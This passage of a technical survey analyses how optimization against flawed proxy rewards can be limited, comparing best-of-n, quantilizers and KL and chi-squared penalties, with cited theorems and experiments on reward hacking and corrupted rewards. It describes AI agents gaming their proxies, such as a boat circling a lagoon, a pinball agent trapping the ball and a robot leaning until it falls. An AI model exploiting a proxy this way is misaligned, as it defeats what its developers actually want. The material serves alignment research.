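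Best-of-n has no sharp cutoff. The best of 100 answers comes from the top 1% of γ only 63% of the time, but from the top 5% more than 99% of the time. The advantage is that best-of-n doesn't require knowing what score marks the top 1%.

If scores are continuous, the winner's percentile *u*, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a density of *n* × *u*^(*n* − 1), while a single draw has a density of 1. Averaging the log of this ratio over the winners, and taking its variance over single draws, gives

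KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* and χ² = (*n* − 1)²/(2*n* − 1).

| | Best-of-100 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 100 | 100 |
| KL divergence | 3.6 nats | 4.6 nats |
| χ² | 49 | 99 |
| Gain with normal scores, in standard deviations | 2.51 | 2.67 |

A quantilizer with q = 1/64 has the same expected score as best-of-100 but a tighter cost bound, 64c instead of 100c. If the designers know the variance of the hidden cost, however, best-of-100 has the better chi-squared bound of the two rules in the table.

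Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which researchers often quote as an exact value, is only an upper bound when the number of possible answers is finite. In their example, γ assigns probability 1/2 to each of two answers. Best-of-n can at most double the better answer's probability, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, although the formula gives 3.6 nats for *n* = 100 and keeps growing with *n*. The formula is accurate when *n*² times the probability of the most likely answer is small, which is usually true for long texts but not for a one-word reply.

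Beirami and colleagues say it is customary to compare training methods by plotting reward against KL divergence. These plots don't show that methods with the same divergence can have very different guarantees. Best-of-100 raises the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most one in 10,000, but another policy with the same KL divergence of 3.6 nats could raise it to 31%. Developers can use the stronger bound if they know that a policy came from best-of-n. As with a quantilizer, the bound is no longer guaranteed if they train a second model to imitate the selected outputs.

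### Penalizing chi-squared divergence

A KL penalty allows very large density ratios because its best policy depends exponentially on the score. If scores lie between 0 and R, an answer can become up to e^(R/β) times as likely. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes penalizing chi-squared divergence as well. The paper defines this divergence as half the variance of the density ratio, and β here follows its convention. The density ratio of the best policy then grows only about linearly with the score and is at most 1 + R/β. With R/β = 10, the limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 for the KL penalty.

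Although the chi-squared penalty applies to an average, it also caps the largest density ratio of its best policy, so that policy's expected hidden cost is at most (1 + R/β)c. The quantilizer with the same cap has an expected score at least as high. If scores have no upper limit, the penalty produces no such cap.

How far a KL penalty lets the policy move from γ also depends on the scale of the scores. If developers replace each score with its percentile, the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under γ. With 1/β = 10, the KL penalty's best policy then makes no answer more than about 10 times as likely as it is under γ. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) approximates this policy with a variant of best-of-n in which the number of answers drawn is one plus a Poisson random number. At equal expected scores, the variant's KL divergence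 from γ is within 0.007 nats of the best policy's. Its largest density ratio equals the average number of answers drawn, so it too has the kind of guarantee a quantilizer has.

Huang and colleagues modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred. DPO amounts to fitting a reward model and applying a KL penalty in one step. They add the chi-squared penalty by changing one line of DPO, replacing the log of the density ratio with the ratio plus its log.

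Their guarantee rests on a version of the chi-squared bound:

average error under the policy ≤ √((1 + χ²) × mean squared error under γ).

The chi-squared penalty suits this problem because developers fit reward models to answers from γ, and so have evidence about the reward model's error on those answers. For any benchmark policy, β can be set so that the trained policy's true reward falls short of the benchmark's by at most an amount proportional to √((1 + χ²)/*m*), where χ² is the benchmark policy's divergence from γ and *m* is the number of comparisons in the training data. Quadrupling the number of comparisons therefore halves the bound. The theorem assumes that people's preferences follow a standard statistical model based on a bounded true reward, and that the model being trained can represent the ideal policy. The bound's constant grows exponentially with the range of the true reward,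 so the bound is more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how well one will do.

An example from the paper shows how the penalties differ. With *m* = 1,000, γ takes a decent action half the time, a worthless one nearly half the time, and each of two rare actions one time in 2,000. The decent action is worth 0.5, one rare action is worth 1, and the other is worth 0. There is a fair chance that neither rare action appears in the data, and the fitted reward model may then rank them in the wrong order. If it does, and β = 0.05, the DPO policy takes the bad rare action 96% of the time. The chi-squared version takes it about 0.5% of the time and otherwise almost always takes the decent action. A stronger KL penalty helps, but then the policy takes the worthless action more often. Even at the best β for each method, DPO loses about 0.03 relative to the decent action and the chi-squared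 version loses about 0.003.

### When best-of-n stops being optimal

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how well best-of-n can do when the reward model has root-mean-square error ε on answers from γ. For best-of-n, 1 + χ² is about *n*/2, so the average error on the winning answer is at most about ε√(*n*/2), or about 7ε at *n* = 100.

A larger *n* makes it more likely that the draws include a good answer, but it also increases this error. The bound on the shortfall from a comparison policy is therefore the sum of a term proportional to 1/*n* and one proportional to ε√*n*. The sum is smallest when *n* is proportional to ε^(−2/3), which makes the bound proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better than this in general, although the best possible method has a shortfall proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, the two shortfalls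 are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Best-of-n comes close to the optimum if the comparison policy's largest density ratio and χ² are both moderate. When answers are simply right or wrong, the natural comparison is a policy that gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as γ. Like a quantilizer, this policy raises the probability of every answer it gives by the same factor, so its largest density ratio is exactly 1 + χ², which is moderate whenever χ² is. Best-of-n falls short of the optimum when the comparison policy is sharply peaked, with a few answers far more likely than under γ.

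Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, samples from the best policy under a chi-squared penalty without any further training:

1. Draw *n* answers from γ and use their scores to calculate a cutoff.
2. Go through a set of draws and accept each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff.
3. Return the first accepted answer.

With a well-chosen β, this achieves the optimal rate. Extra draws don't weaken the guarantee as they can in best-of-n, where *n* also determines how far the policy departs from γ. Here β determines that, and *n* only has to be large enough to find an acceptable answer.

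### Measured over-optimization

For some years, the standard evidence on over-optimization was a set of curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton published in 2022. They used one reward model as the true reward and trained the proxies on its preferences. The true reward rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. More recent work tests specific predictions, and some of it uses a true reward that doesn't come from another model.

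Huang and colleagues measured accuracy on problems with known answers, comparing best-of-n at *n* = 8,192 with their pessimistic method at its best β. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, Phi-3-Mini, on a set of elementary school maths problems.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
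| Gemma (2 billion) | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama (3 billion) | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |

With the smallest reward model, choosing the best of 8,192 answers is worse than taking the first. With the two largest, heavy selection still helps a good deal, and the pessimistic method has no clear advantage. On two other sets of problems, many of the differences were within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the answers are either right or wrong, a case in which best-of-n should do well under their theory. These models are small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of where a frontier system's performance would start to decline.

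Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which further optimization of the proxy lowers the true reward. For best-of-n and similar methods, they argue that the true reward changes direction at most once as *n* grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

For example, suppose the true reward equals the proxy percentile up to the 95th and is zero above it. A single draw has an average true reward of 0.45. With best-of-*n*, the average peaks at 0.62 when *n* = 4 and falls to 0.006 when *n* = 100. Developers who have true scores for a sample of answers can find this peak in advance, using an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues. But they could also see from the same sample that the top 5% of answers by proxy score have zero true reward. If they discarded those answers and took the highest-scoring one left, they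 could get close to 0.95, so reducing *n* isn't necessarily the best use of the data.

They state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the proxy and for those above the 99th, and 0 for all others.

| *n* | 1 | 2 | 7 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.110 | 0.130 | 0.088 | 0.634 |

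The average rises, falls and rises again. A developer who tried values of *n* up to 7 would conclude that more sampling does harm, although the average with 100 draws is nearly five times the average with two. The average has at most one turning point if the true reward turns at most once along the proxy ranking, as in the previous example. Developers can't check this condition without true scores for the highest-ranked answers, which are rare in an ordinary sample.

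In their main experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter model to write 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. They trained much smaller reward models as proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and in some runs made a quarter of the labels wrong. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell, and they could recover the peak by tuning *n*, or by choosing randomly among the *n* answers with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked. In others, optimizing the proxy lowered true reward from the start, so the best policy was the reference model itself. The true reward was again the score of another reward model, so an answer that exploits a fault shared by that model and the proxy would count as an improvement.

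## What is assumed about the proxy's errors

The cost bound c/q assumes that the proxy never underrates an action and that its errors are small on average under γ. Weaker assumptions give weaker guarantees, and designers who assume nothing about the errors can prove nothing useful about any rule. Designers who know enough about the errors can safely let the system maximize.

### Why some assumption is necessary

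Everitt and colleagues also prove a negative result about agents whose observed rewards may be corrupt. If any true reward between 0 and 1 can accompany any observed reward, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which a true reward of 0.9 becomes 0.1, 0.3 becomes 0.7 and so on, while the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell which environment it is in, so it behaves identically in both, and its average true rewards in them add up to 1. Suppose the best policy in the first environment earns 0.9 per step and the worst earns 0.1. In the mirror image, the worst policy becomes the best and earns 0.9. An agent that earns 0.7 in the first environment has a regret of 0.2 there, but earns 0.3 in the mirror image, where its regret is 0.6. Whatever the agent does, the two regrets add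 up to 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more.

The house robot that gets a maximum reward reading in the shower can't tell whether that reading is corrupt. It could stay out of the shower and bake cakes, but the reward for cakes may be the corrupt one, and its owners may really want it to shower.

With many options, the agent is worse off than the theorem implies. Suppose it can stay in any of 100 states and observes the same reward in all of them. There must be a state where it spends at most 1% of its time, and that state may be the only one with any true reward. The agent's regret is then at least 0.99, and an agent that picks a state at random does just as well.

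A realistic assumption about the proxy's errors has to allow a few very large ones and limit how common they are, as a bound on γ's average hidden cost does. Everitt and colleagues point out that all of their examples violate the stricter assumption that the observed and true rewards never differ by more than a small amount ε. The boat that circles in the lagoon, for instance, scores highly and makes no progress in the race. If the stricter assumption held, an agent that maximized the observed reward would fall at most 2ε short of the best possible true reward, and mild optimization would be unnecessary.

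### Limits in one direction

Carey keeps the assumption that γ's average hidden cost is at most c, but lets the proxy underrate actions as well as overrate them, so a hidden cost can be negative. The rule with the best guarantee then depends on which kind of error is bounded.

Suppose the proxy never underrates an action by more than *b*. Adding *b* to every hidden cost makes them all non-negative, so the original derivation applies to the adjusted costs. Subtracting *b* again at the end gives

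expected hidden cost ≤ (c + *b*)/q − *b*.

If c = 1 and q = 0.1, this limit is 10 when *b* is 0 and 19 when *b* is 1. Quantilizing still gives the best guarantee, for the same reasons as before.

Now suppose that no hidden cost exceeds B, but that the proxy can underrate actions without limit. A maximizer guarantees the highest proxy utility minus B, and imitation guarantees γ's average proxy utility minus c. A quantilizer that discards any actions guarantees only its own expected proxy utility minus B, which is no better than the maximizer's guarantee. The discarded actions might have enormous hidden benefits, which could keep γ's average cost below c even if every action the quantilizer keeps has a cost of B.

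In the example with four kinds of plan, γ's average score is 1.315 and the top score is 100. If c = 1 and B = 50, maximizing guarantees 50, imitation guarantees 0.315, and quantilizing with q = 0.1 guarantees −45.85. If B = 1,000, maximizing guarantees −900, so imitation is best.

(The theorem in Carey's paper goes too far here. It implies that no rule can guarantee more than imitation does, which the maximizer with B = 50 disproves. The proof supports a weaker claim, that no rule can guarantee more than the better of maximizing and imitating, and this is enough for the conclusion.)

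If neither kind of error has a limit, only exact imitation of γ has a guarantee. Any other rule makes some action more likely than under γ and another less likely. The first action could have a large hidden harm and the second a large hidden benefit, in proportions that cancel under γ. The two would not cancel under the new rule, and the net harm could be arbitrarily large. Even a tiny departure from γ is enough, and a learned imitator always departs a little, so no practical system has a guarantee in this case.

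| What the designers know about the hidden cost | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| Never below −*b* | A quantilizer | Its expected proxy utility − (c + *b*)/q + *b* |
| Never above B | Maximizing or imitating | The larger of the top proxy utility − B and γ's average proxy utility − c |
| No limit either way | Exact imitation | γ's average proxy utility − c |

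The first row is the natural choice for a confined task, where unexpected harm is much easier to imagine than unexpected benefit. It fits open-ended work less well. Suppose a laboratory's proxy for a good project is the number of papers it produces, and one slow project in 1,000 leads to a discovery worth 10,000 more than its papers suggest. That discovery lowers γ's average hidden cost by 10. If the designers measure an average hidden cost of 1, the other projects must cause an average harm of 11, perhaps through unsound results. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that favours fast projects would discard the slow one and could have a hidden cost of 110.

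The designers can recover a guarantee by counting harms separately from unrecorded benefits. If the overstatements alone average 11, the quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most 11/q, however much the proxy underrates other actions. But the designers need a separate record of each kind of error, not just a net total. The guarantee also doesn't bring back the discovery, so imitation might still be the better choice.

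### Three flawed games

Carey tried quantilizing on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed proxy.

| Task | Proxy | True score | What a proxy optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Speed in reaching the finish | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | How far a one-legged robot leans forward | Time before falling plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
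| Video Pinball | In-game score | The same score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball |

Carey used recorded human play as the base distribution, with 901 episodes of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. For each quantilizer, Carey ranked the episodes by proxy score, kept the top fraction and trained a neural network to copy the moves in them. Carey also trained an imitator on all the episodes, and used reinforcement learning to train an optimizer to maximize the proxy.

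The optimizers earned high proxy scores but low true scores, and the quantilizers beat them on true score in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than the imitator, while larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

This is nearly the reverse of what the theory might lead one to expect. Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks with a guarantee, because the penalty can only lower the true score. In the other two, Carey places no limit on how far the proxy can underrate an episode. But a guarantee only sets a minimum and doesn't imply that a quantilizer will beat imitation. The trained networks may also have been poor approximations of quantilizers. In Video Pinball, their proxy scores showed no clear trend as q fell, whereas an exact quantilizer's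 expected proxy score can't fall when q does. With q = 0.01, the network had only about four games to learn from.

Hopper's success probably has a different cause. When people controlled the robot, episodes with more forward lean also tended to have higher true scores, so selecting for lean selected for skill. Neither an average hidden cost nor a one-sided limit describes this correlation between lean and true score.

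### A proxy that correlates with the true value

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base a guarantee on the correlation between the proxy and the true value under a trusted policy. They argue that designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in the behaviour they have in mind. For example, average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow as long as people drive normally. This condition does not limit the proxy's errors on behaviour that the trusted policy never produces, and it allows arbitrarily large errors on behaviour that the policy rarely produces.

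To derive the guarantee, rescale the proxy utility and the true value so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under γ. Call the rescaled versions *u* and *v*, and their correlation *r*. Then write

*v* = *ru* + *e*.

Under γ, the remainder *e* averages 0, has variance 1 − *r*² and is uncorrelated with *u*.

Suppose a rule raises the average of *u* from 0 to *g*. The average of *v* then rises by *rg* plus the average of *e* under the new rule, which equals the covariance between *e* and the density ratio under γ. The density ratio has variance χ², but *g*² of this variance comes from the part of the ratio that rises in a straight line with *u*, and *e* is uncorrelated with that part. Only the remaining variance, χ² − *g*², can work against the designers. The same inequality as in the earlier chi-squared bound then gives

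gain in true value ≥ *rg* − √((1 − *r*²)(χ² − *g*²)).

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, reach the same bound by solving for the worst true reward that has the given correlation. Because that worst reward exists, nobody can prove a better bound from *r* alone. Laidlaw and colleagues have an earlier and slightly weaker version,

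gain in true value ≥ (*g* − √((1 − *r*²)χ²))/*r*,

which results from splitting the proxy into *r* times the true value plus a remainder, instead of the other way round.

The table applies both bounds to best-of-*n* with normally distributed proxy scores and *r* = 0.9. The last column gives the actual gain if the proxy and the true value are jointly normal. All gains are in standard deviations of true value.

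| *n* | Bound of Liu and colleagues | Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | Gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 1.38 |
| 100 | −0.60 | −0.61 | 2.26 |

The guaranteed gain peaks at about 0.80 when *n* = 8 and falls below zero a little before *n* = 60. With a correlation of 0.99, best-of-100 still guarantees a gain of 1.56. With a correlation of 0.5, even best-of-10 guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.42.

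A correlation of 0.9 mostly reflects ordinary actions, but best-of-100 mostly selects from the top few per cent. In the worst case for *n* = 100, an action two standard deviations above average on the proxy has a true value of 1.5, but the true value falls to −0.9 at 2.5 standard deviations and to −2.6 at 3. This collapse is consistent with the overall correlation because only about 2% of the draws from γ score above 2. It does not occur in a joint normal distribution.

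Best-of-2 loses very little in the worst case because its density ratio rises almost linearly with the score. If scores were uniformly distributed, the rise would be exactly linear, the penalty term would disappear, and the correlation alone would fix the gain at *rg*.

A quantilizer's density ratio jumps from 0 to 1/q, which leaves more variance through which the remainder can reduce the gain. With normal scores and *r* = 0.9, the best quantilizer uses a q of about 0.2 and guarantees a gain of only 0.64, less than best-of-8. The best rule guarantees 0.81. It discards actions below a cutoff and weights the others in proportion to how far they exceed it. So the quantilizer is the best rule for designers who know only a limit on average hidden cost, but not for those who know only a correlation. Almost any method of restraining a system is optimal for some set of errors, so designers must decide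 which set describes their proxy before calling a method optimal.

Using this bound requires reliable true values for a sample of actions from γ. A modest sample is enough to estimate an ordinary correlation, but rare disasters are again a problem. Suppose one action in 100,000 has a true value 1,000 standard deviations below normal. A sample of 1,000 actions will miss it 99% of the time and may show a correlation of 0.9. The actual correlation is then about 0.27, because this kind of action accounts for most of the variance in true value. Assuming a high correlation therefore means assuming that γ has no such disasters, or that the proxy already gives them terrible scores.

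### Tests of the correlated-proxy bound

The bound extends to long tasks if the density ratio compares how often two policies visit each combination of state and action, much like the comparison of state visits in Kosoy's quantilal policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties based only on the choice of actions fail to give a similar guarantee. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy rewards saving money on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the trusted policy's choices, but the patient's blood sugar gradually moves far outside the healthy range.

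They trained policies on five tasks with known flaws in the proxy. To estimate the density ratio, they trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the trusted policy's. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits | Trained on the true reward |
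|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes in a gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the trusted one. The chi-squared penalty on visits improved on the trusted policy in every task, but by very different amounts. In insulin dosing it closed about 86% of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward, and in the pandemic task only about 11%. (A chatbot's answer is a single decision, so penalizing actions and penalizing visits are the same thing there.)

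These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance. Liu and colleagues object that Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to pick the penalty strength, which developers can't do when they don't know the true reward. In the gridworld, the penalized policy scored higher than one trained on the true reward, so imperfect training must explain some of the differences. For the chatbot, the "true" reward was the score of a larger reward model.

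Liu and colleagues trained policies against the worst true reward consistent with an assumed correlation. They found that the earlier method's policies sometimes entered states the trusted policy never visits, where a correlation under that policy offers no protection, however high it is. The second network was trained too briefly to detect the very large density ratios there. Training it longer reduced these visits and improved worst-case performance.

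Liu and colleagues' policies had the highest worst-case reward and remained competitive on true reward. But the worst-case figures leave out any run that enters states the trusted policy never visits, which is the behaviour with the least protection. They report the time spent in those states separately. They chose the assumed correlation for each task by searching for the value with the best worst-case return, which ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. A policy's guarantee holds only if the real correlation is at least as high as the assumed one.

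Another version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This rules out many far-fetched rewards, and the version performed best when the assumption held. It performed worse when the true reward included features that were missing from training, while the version without the assumption was barely affected.

### Choosing q from a generalization bound

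The earlier proposal to derive q from a generalization bound measures the proxy's quality differently. A generalization bound limits a learned model's average error on new examples from its training distribution. The simplest way to get one is to test the model on labelled examples held back from training.

Suppose the true value of a plan lies between 0 and 1, as does the proxy's estimate, and the proxy's average absolute error on 10,000 held-back plans from γ is 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality then gives 95% confidence that the average error under γ is below about 0.022. Absolute errors are never negative, so a quantilizer's average error is at most 0.022/q. This bound is 0.22 for q = 0.1, but 2.2 for q = 0.01, which guarantees nothing because no error can exceed 1. The designers can choose the q with the best guaranteed value, and a more accurate proxy permits a smaller q.

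The full proposal uses a model that predicts a probability density over each plan's possible true values. The bound limits the model's average *surprise* under γ, which is the negative log of the density it gave to the true value. With a constant added so that it can't be negative, surprise obeys the same inequality as hidden cost, so capping the density ratio at 1/q lets its average grow by at most a factor of 1/q. The system then finds the policy with the highest average value under the worst true values that satisfy this limit.

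The result is often a quantilizer, but not always. If the model's estimates for the highest-scoring plans are very uncertain, a low true value for them would cause little surprise, so the limit doesn't rule it out, and the policy avoids those plans. This gives a formal reason for the trimmed rule discussed earlier, which skips suspiciously high scores. To justify trimming, designers have to know that the model can identify which of its estimates are unreliable.

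The labels have to reflect what the designers want, including avoiding harms that are hard to see. If the labelers overlook the same harms that the proxy leaves out, the measured error will be too low and the bound will be wrong. Bounds from theory alone don't require held-back examples, but they can be loose. A loose bound is safe but reduces performance. For example, one such bound on the error rate of a network that reads handwritten digits is about 16%, while the estimated rate is 1.8%.

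### Checking rewards from somewhere else

All of these guarantees get weaker as the system optimizes harder. In some settings, the agent can find out where the reward is wrong, and then it doesn't need to limit how hard it optimizes.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so if a corrupt state gives a high reward signal, the agent gets no evidence against it. Everitt and colleagues study *decoupled* feedback, where an agent in one state can also receive information about the rewards of other states. For example, the robot could leave the shower and ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful.

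Suppose at most *m* states are corrupt, and reports received in all other states are correct. The agent can learn a state's true reward if it can receive reports about that state in a state known not to be corrupt, or in more than 2*m* states. If *m* is three, reports from seven states are enough, because at least four are correct and form a majority.

If every state meets one of these conditions, and the agent can always get from any state to any other, it learns the entire true reward function in finite expected time. An agent that maximizes expected true reward then has *sublinear* regret, meaning that its average regret per step falls to zero. Without decoupled feedback, the same kind of agent can have nearly the worst possible regret. Decoupled feedback therefore makes the agent safe by giving it better information, without reducing its long-run performance.

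Whether the conditions hold depends on how the agent learns:

- If people evaluate situations while the agent is back in a secure laboratory, they can check every state from a safe one.
- If the agent learns values from stories, it can hear about almost any situation from many different places, so a majority vote may work.
- If the agent infers a person's goals from their actions, each observation concerns only the few states that are reachable from the present one. A corrupt state may then escape checking.

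The vote works because the errors depend on where the agent is, not on what it asks about. A faulty sensor in the shower meets this condition, but a supervisor with a mistaken idea about showers does not, because they will give the same wrong report in every room. Everitt and colleagues therefore limit the result to sensory corruption and suggest that mistaken evaluations need different assumptions. They also leave open what happens if the agent can influence which states are corrupt.

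Learning can also be slow and dangerous. The proof uses an agent that wanders at random until it has received every possible report. With 100 states, four actions and journeys of up to ten steps on average, the proof's upper bound on the expected time is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps. A sensible agent would need far fewer, but it would still have to visit states before knowing whether they are harmful. As with the threshold rule, the theorem assumes there are no traps.

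### When safety costs no capability

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) describes a different way for the trade-off to disappear. The *alignment tax* is the capability a model loses when developers make it safe. The paper is purely theoretical and assumes that a model represents safety and capability as directions in the space of its internal activations. Training shifts the activations, and developers limit the size of the shift to a budget B (which here no longer means the maximum harm). The safety gain is how far the shift goes in the safety direction, and the capability gain is how far it goes in the capability direction.

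If the angle between the two directions is α, the greatest possible safety gain for a given capability gain is

safety gain = (capability gain) × cos α + sin α × √(B² − (capability gain)²).

When the directions are at right angles, cos α is 0 and sin α is 1, so developers can use the whole budget for safety without losing capability. At 60 degrees, they can still get 87% of the maximum safety gain without changing capability. Young defines the *tax rate* as cos² α, which is 0 at right angles and 0.25 at 60 degrees.

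Even when safety and capability are at right angles, improving one leaves less of the budget for improving the other. Developers who want equal gains in both can get at most 71% of the maximum in each. Improving safety doesn't reduce the capability the model already has, only how much more it can gain.

When the angle is zero, the two directions are the same, so the equation implies that safety and capability rise together. Young instead describes the trade-off at this angle as unavoidable. Safety and capability conflict only when the angle is greater than 90 degrees. At 120 degrees, getting the full safety gain lowers capability by half the budget. The tax rate is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, so it measures how strongly safety and capability are linked, but not whether the link helps or hurts.

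Young expects many links to weaken as models grow, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles. If 100 capabilities have nothing to do with safety, their expected combined tax rate in a space of 4,096 dimensions is about 2.4%. Other links may come from the tasks themselves. Persuading and manipulating both require an understanding of what the listener believes, and a larger model won't separate them. Developers could distinguish the two kinds of link by measuring the tax rate for each capability in models of increasing size. If the rate falls towards zero, the link is accidental, and if it levels off, the link is probably inherent in the task.

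Young notes that the theory fits several earlier experiments, including one in which safety training lowered performance by less than 1% on most benchmarks, but does not count them as evidence because many other theories would fit them too. The analysis covers a model's average behaviour and small changes to the model, so it does not apply to large changes or to users who deliberately try to provoke harmful answers.

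It also takes the safety direction as given. Developers would have to find this direction by examining the model's activations on examples they have labelled safe or unsafe, and Young acknowledges that the direction they find may miss the property they care about. The safety direction is then itself a proxy, and the equation gives only the capability lost by moving along it and does not bound the harm that the proxy misses.
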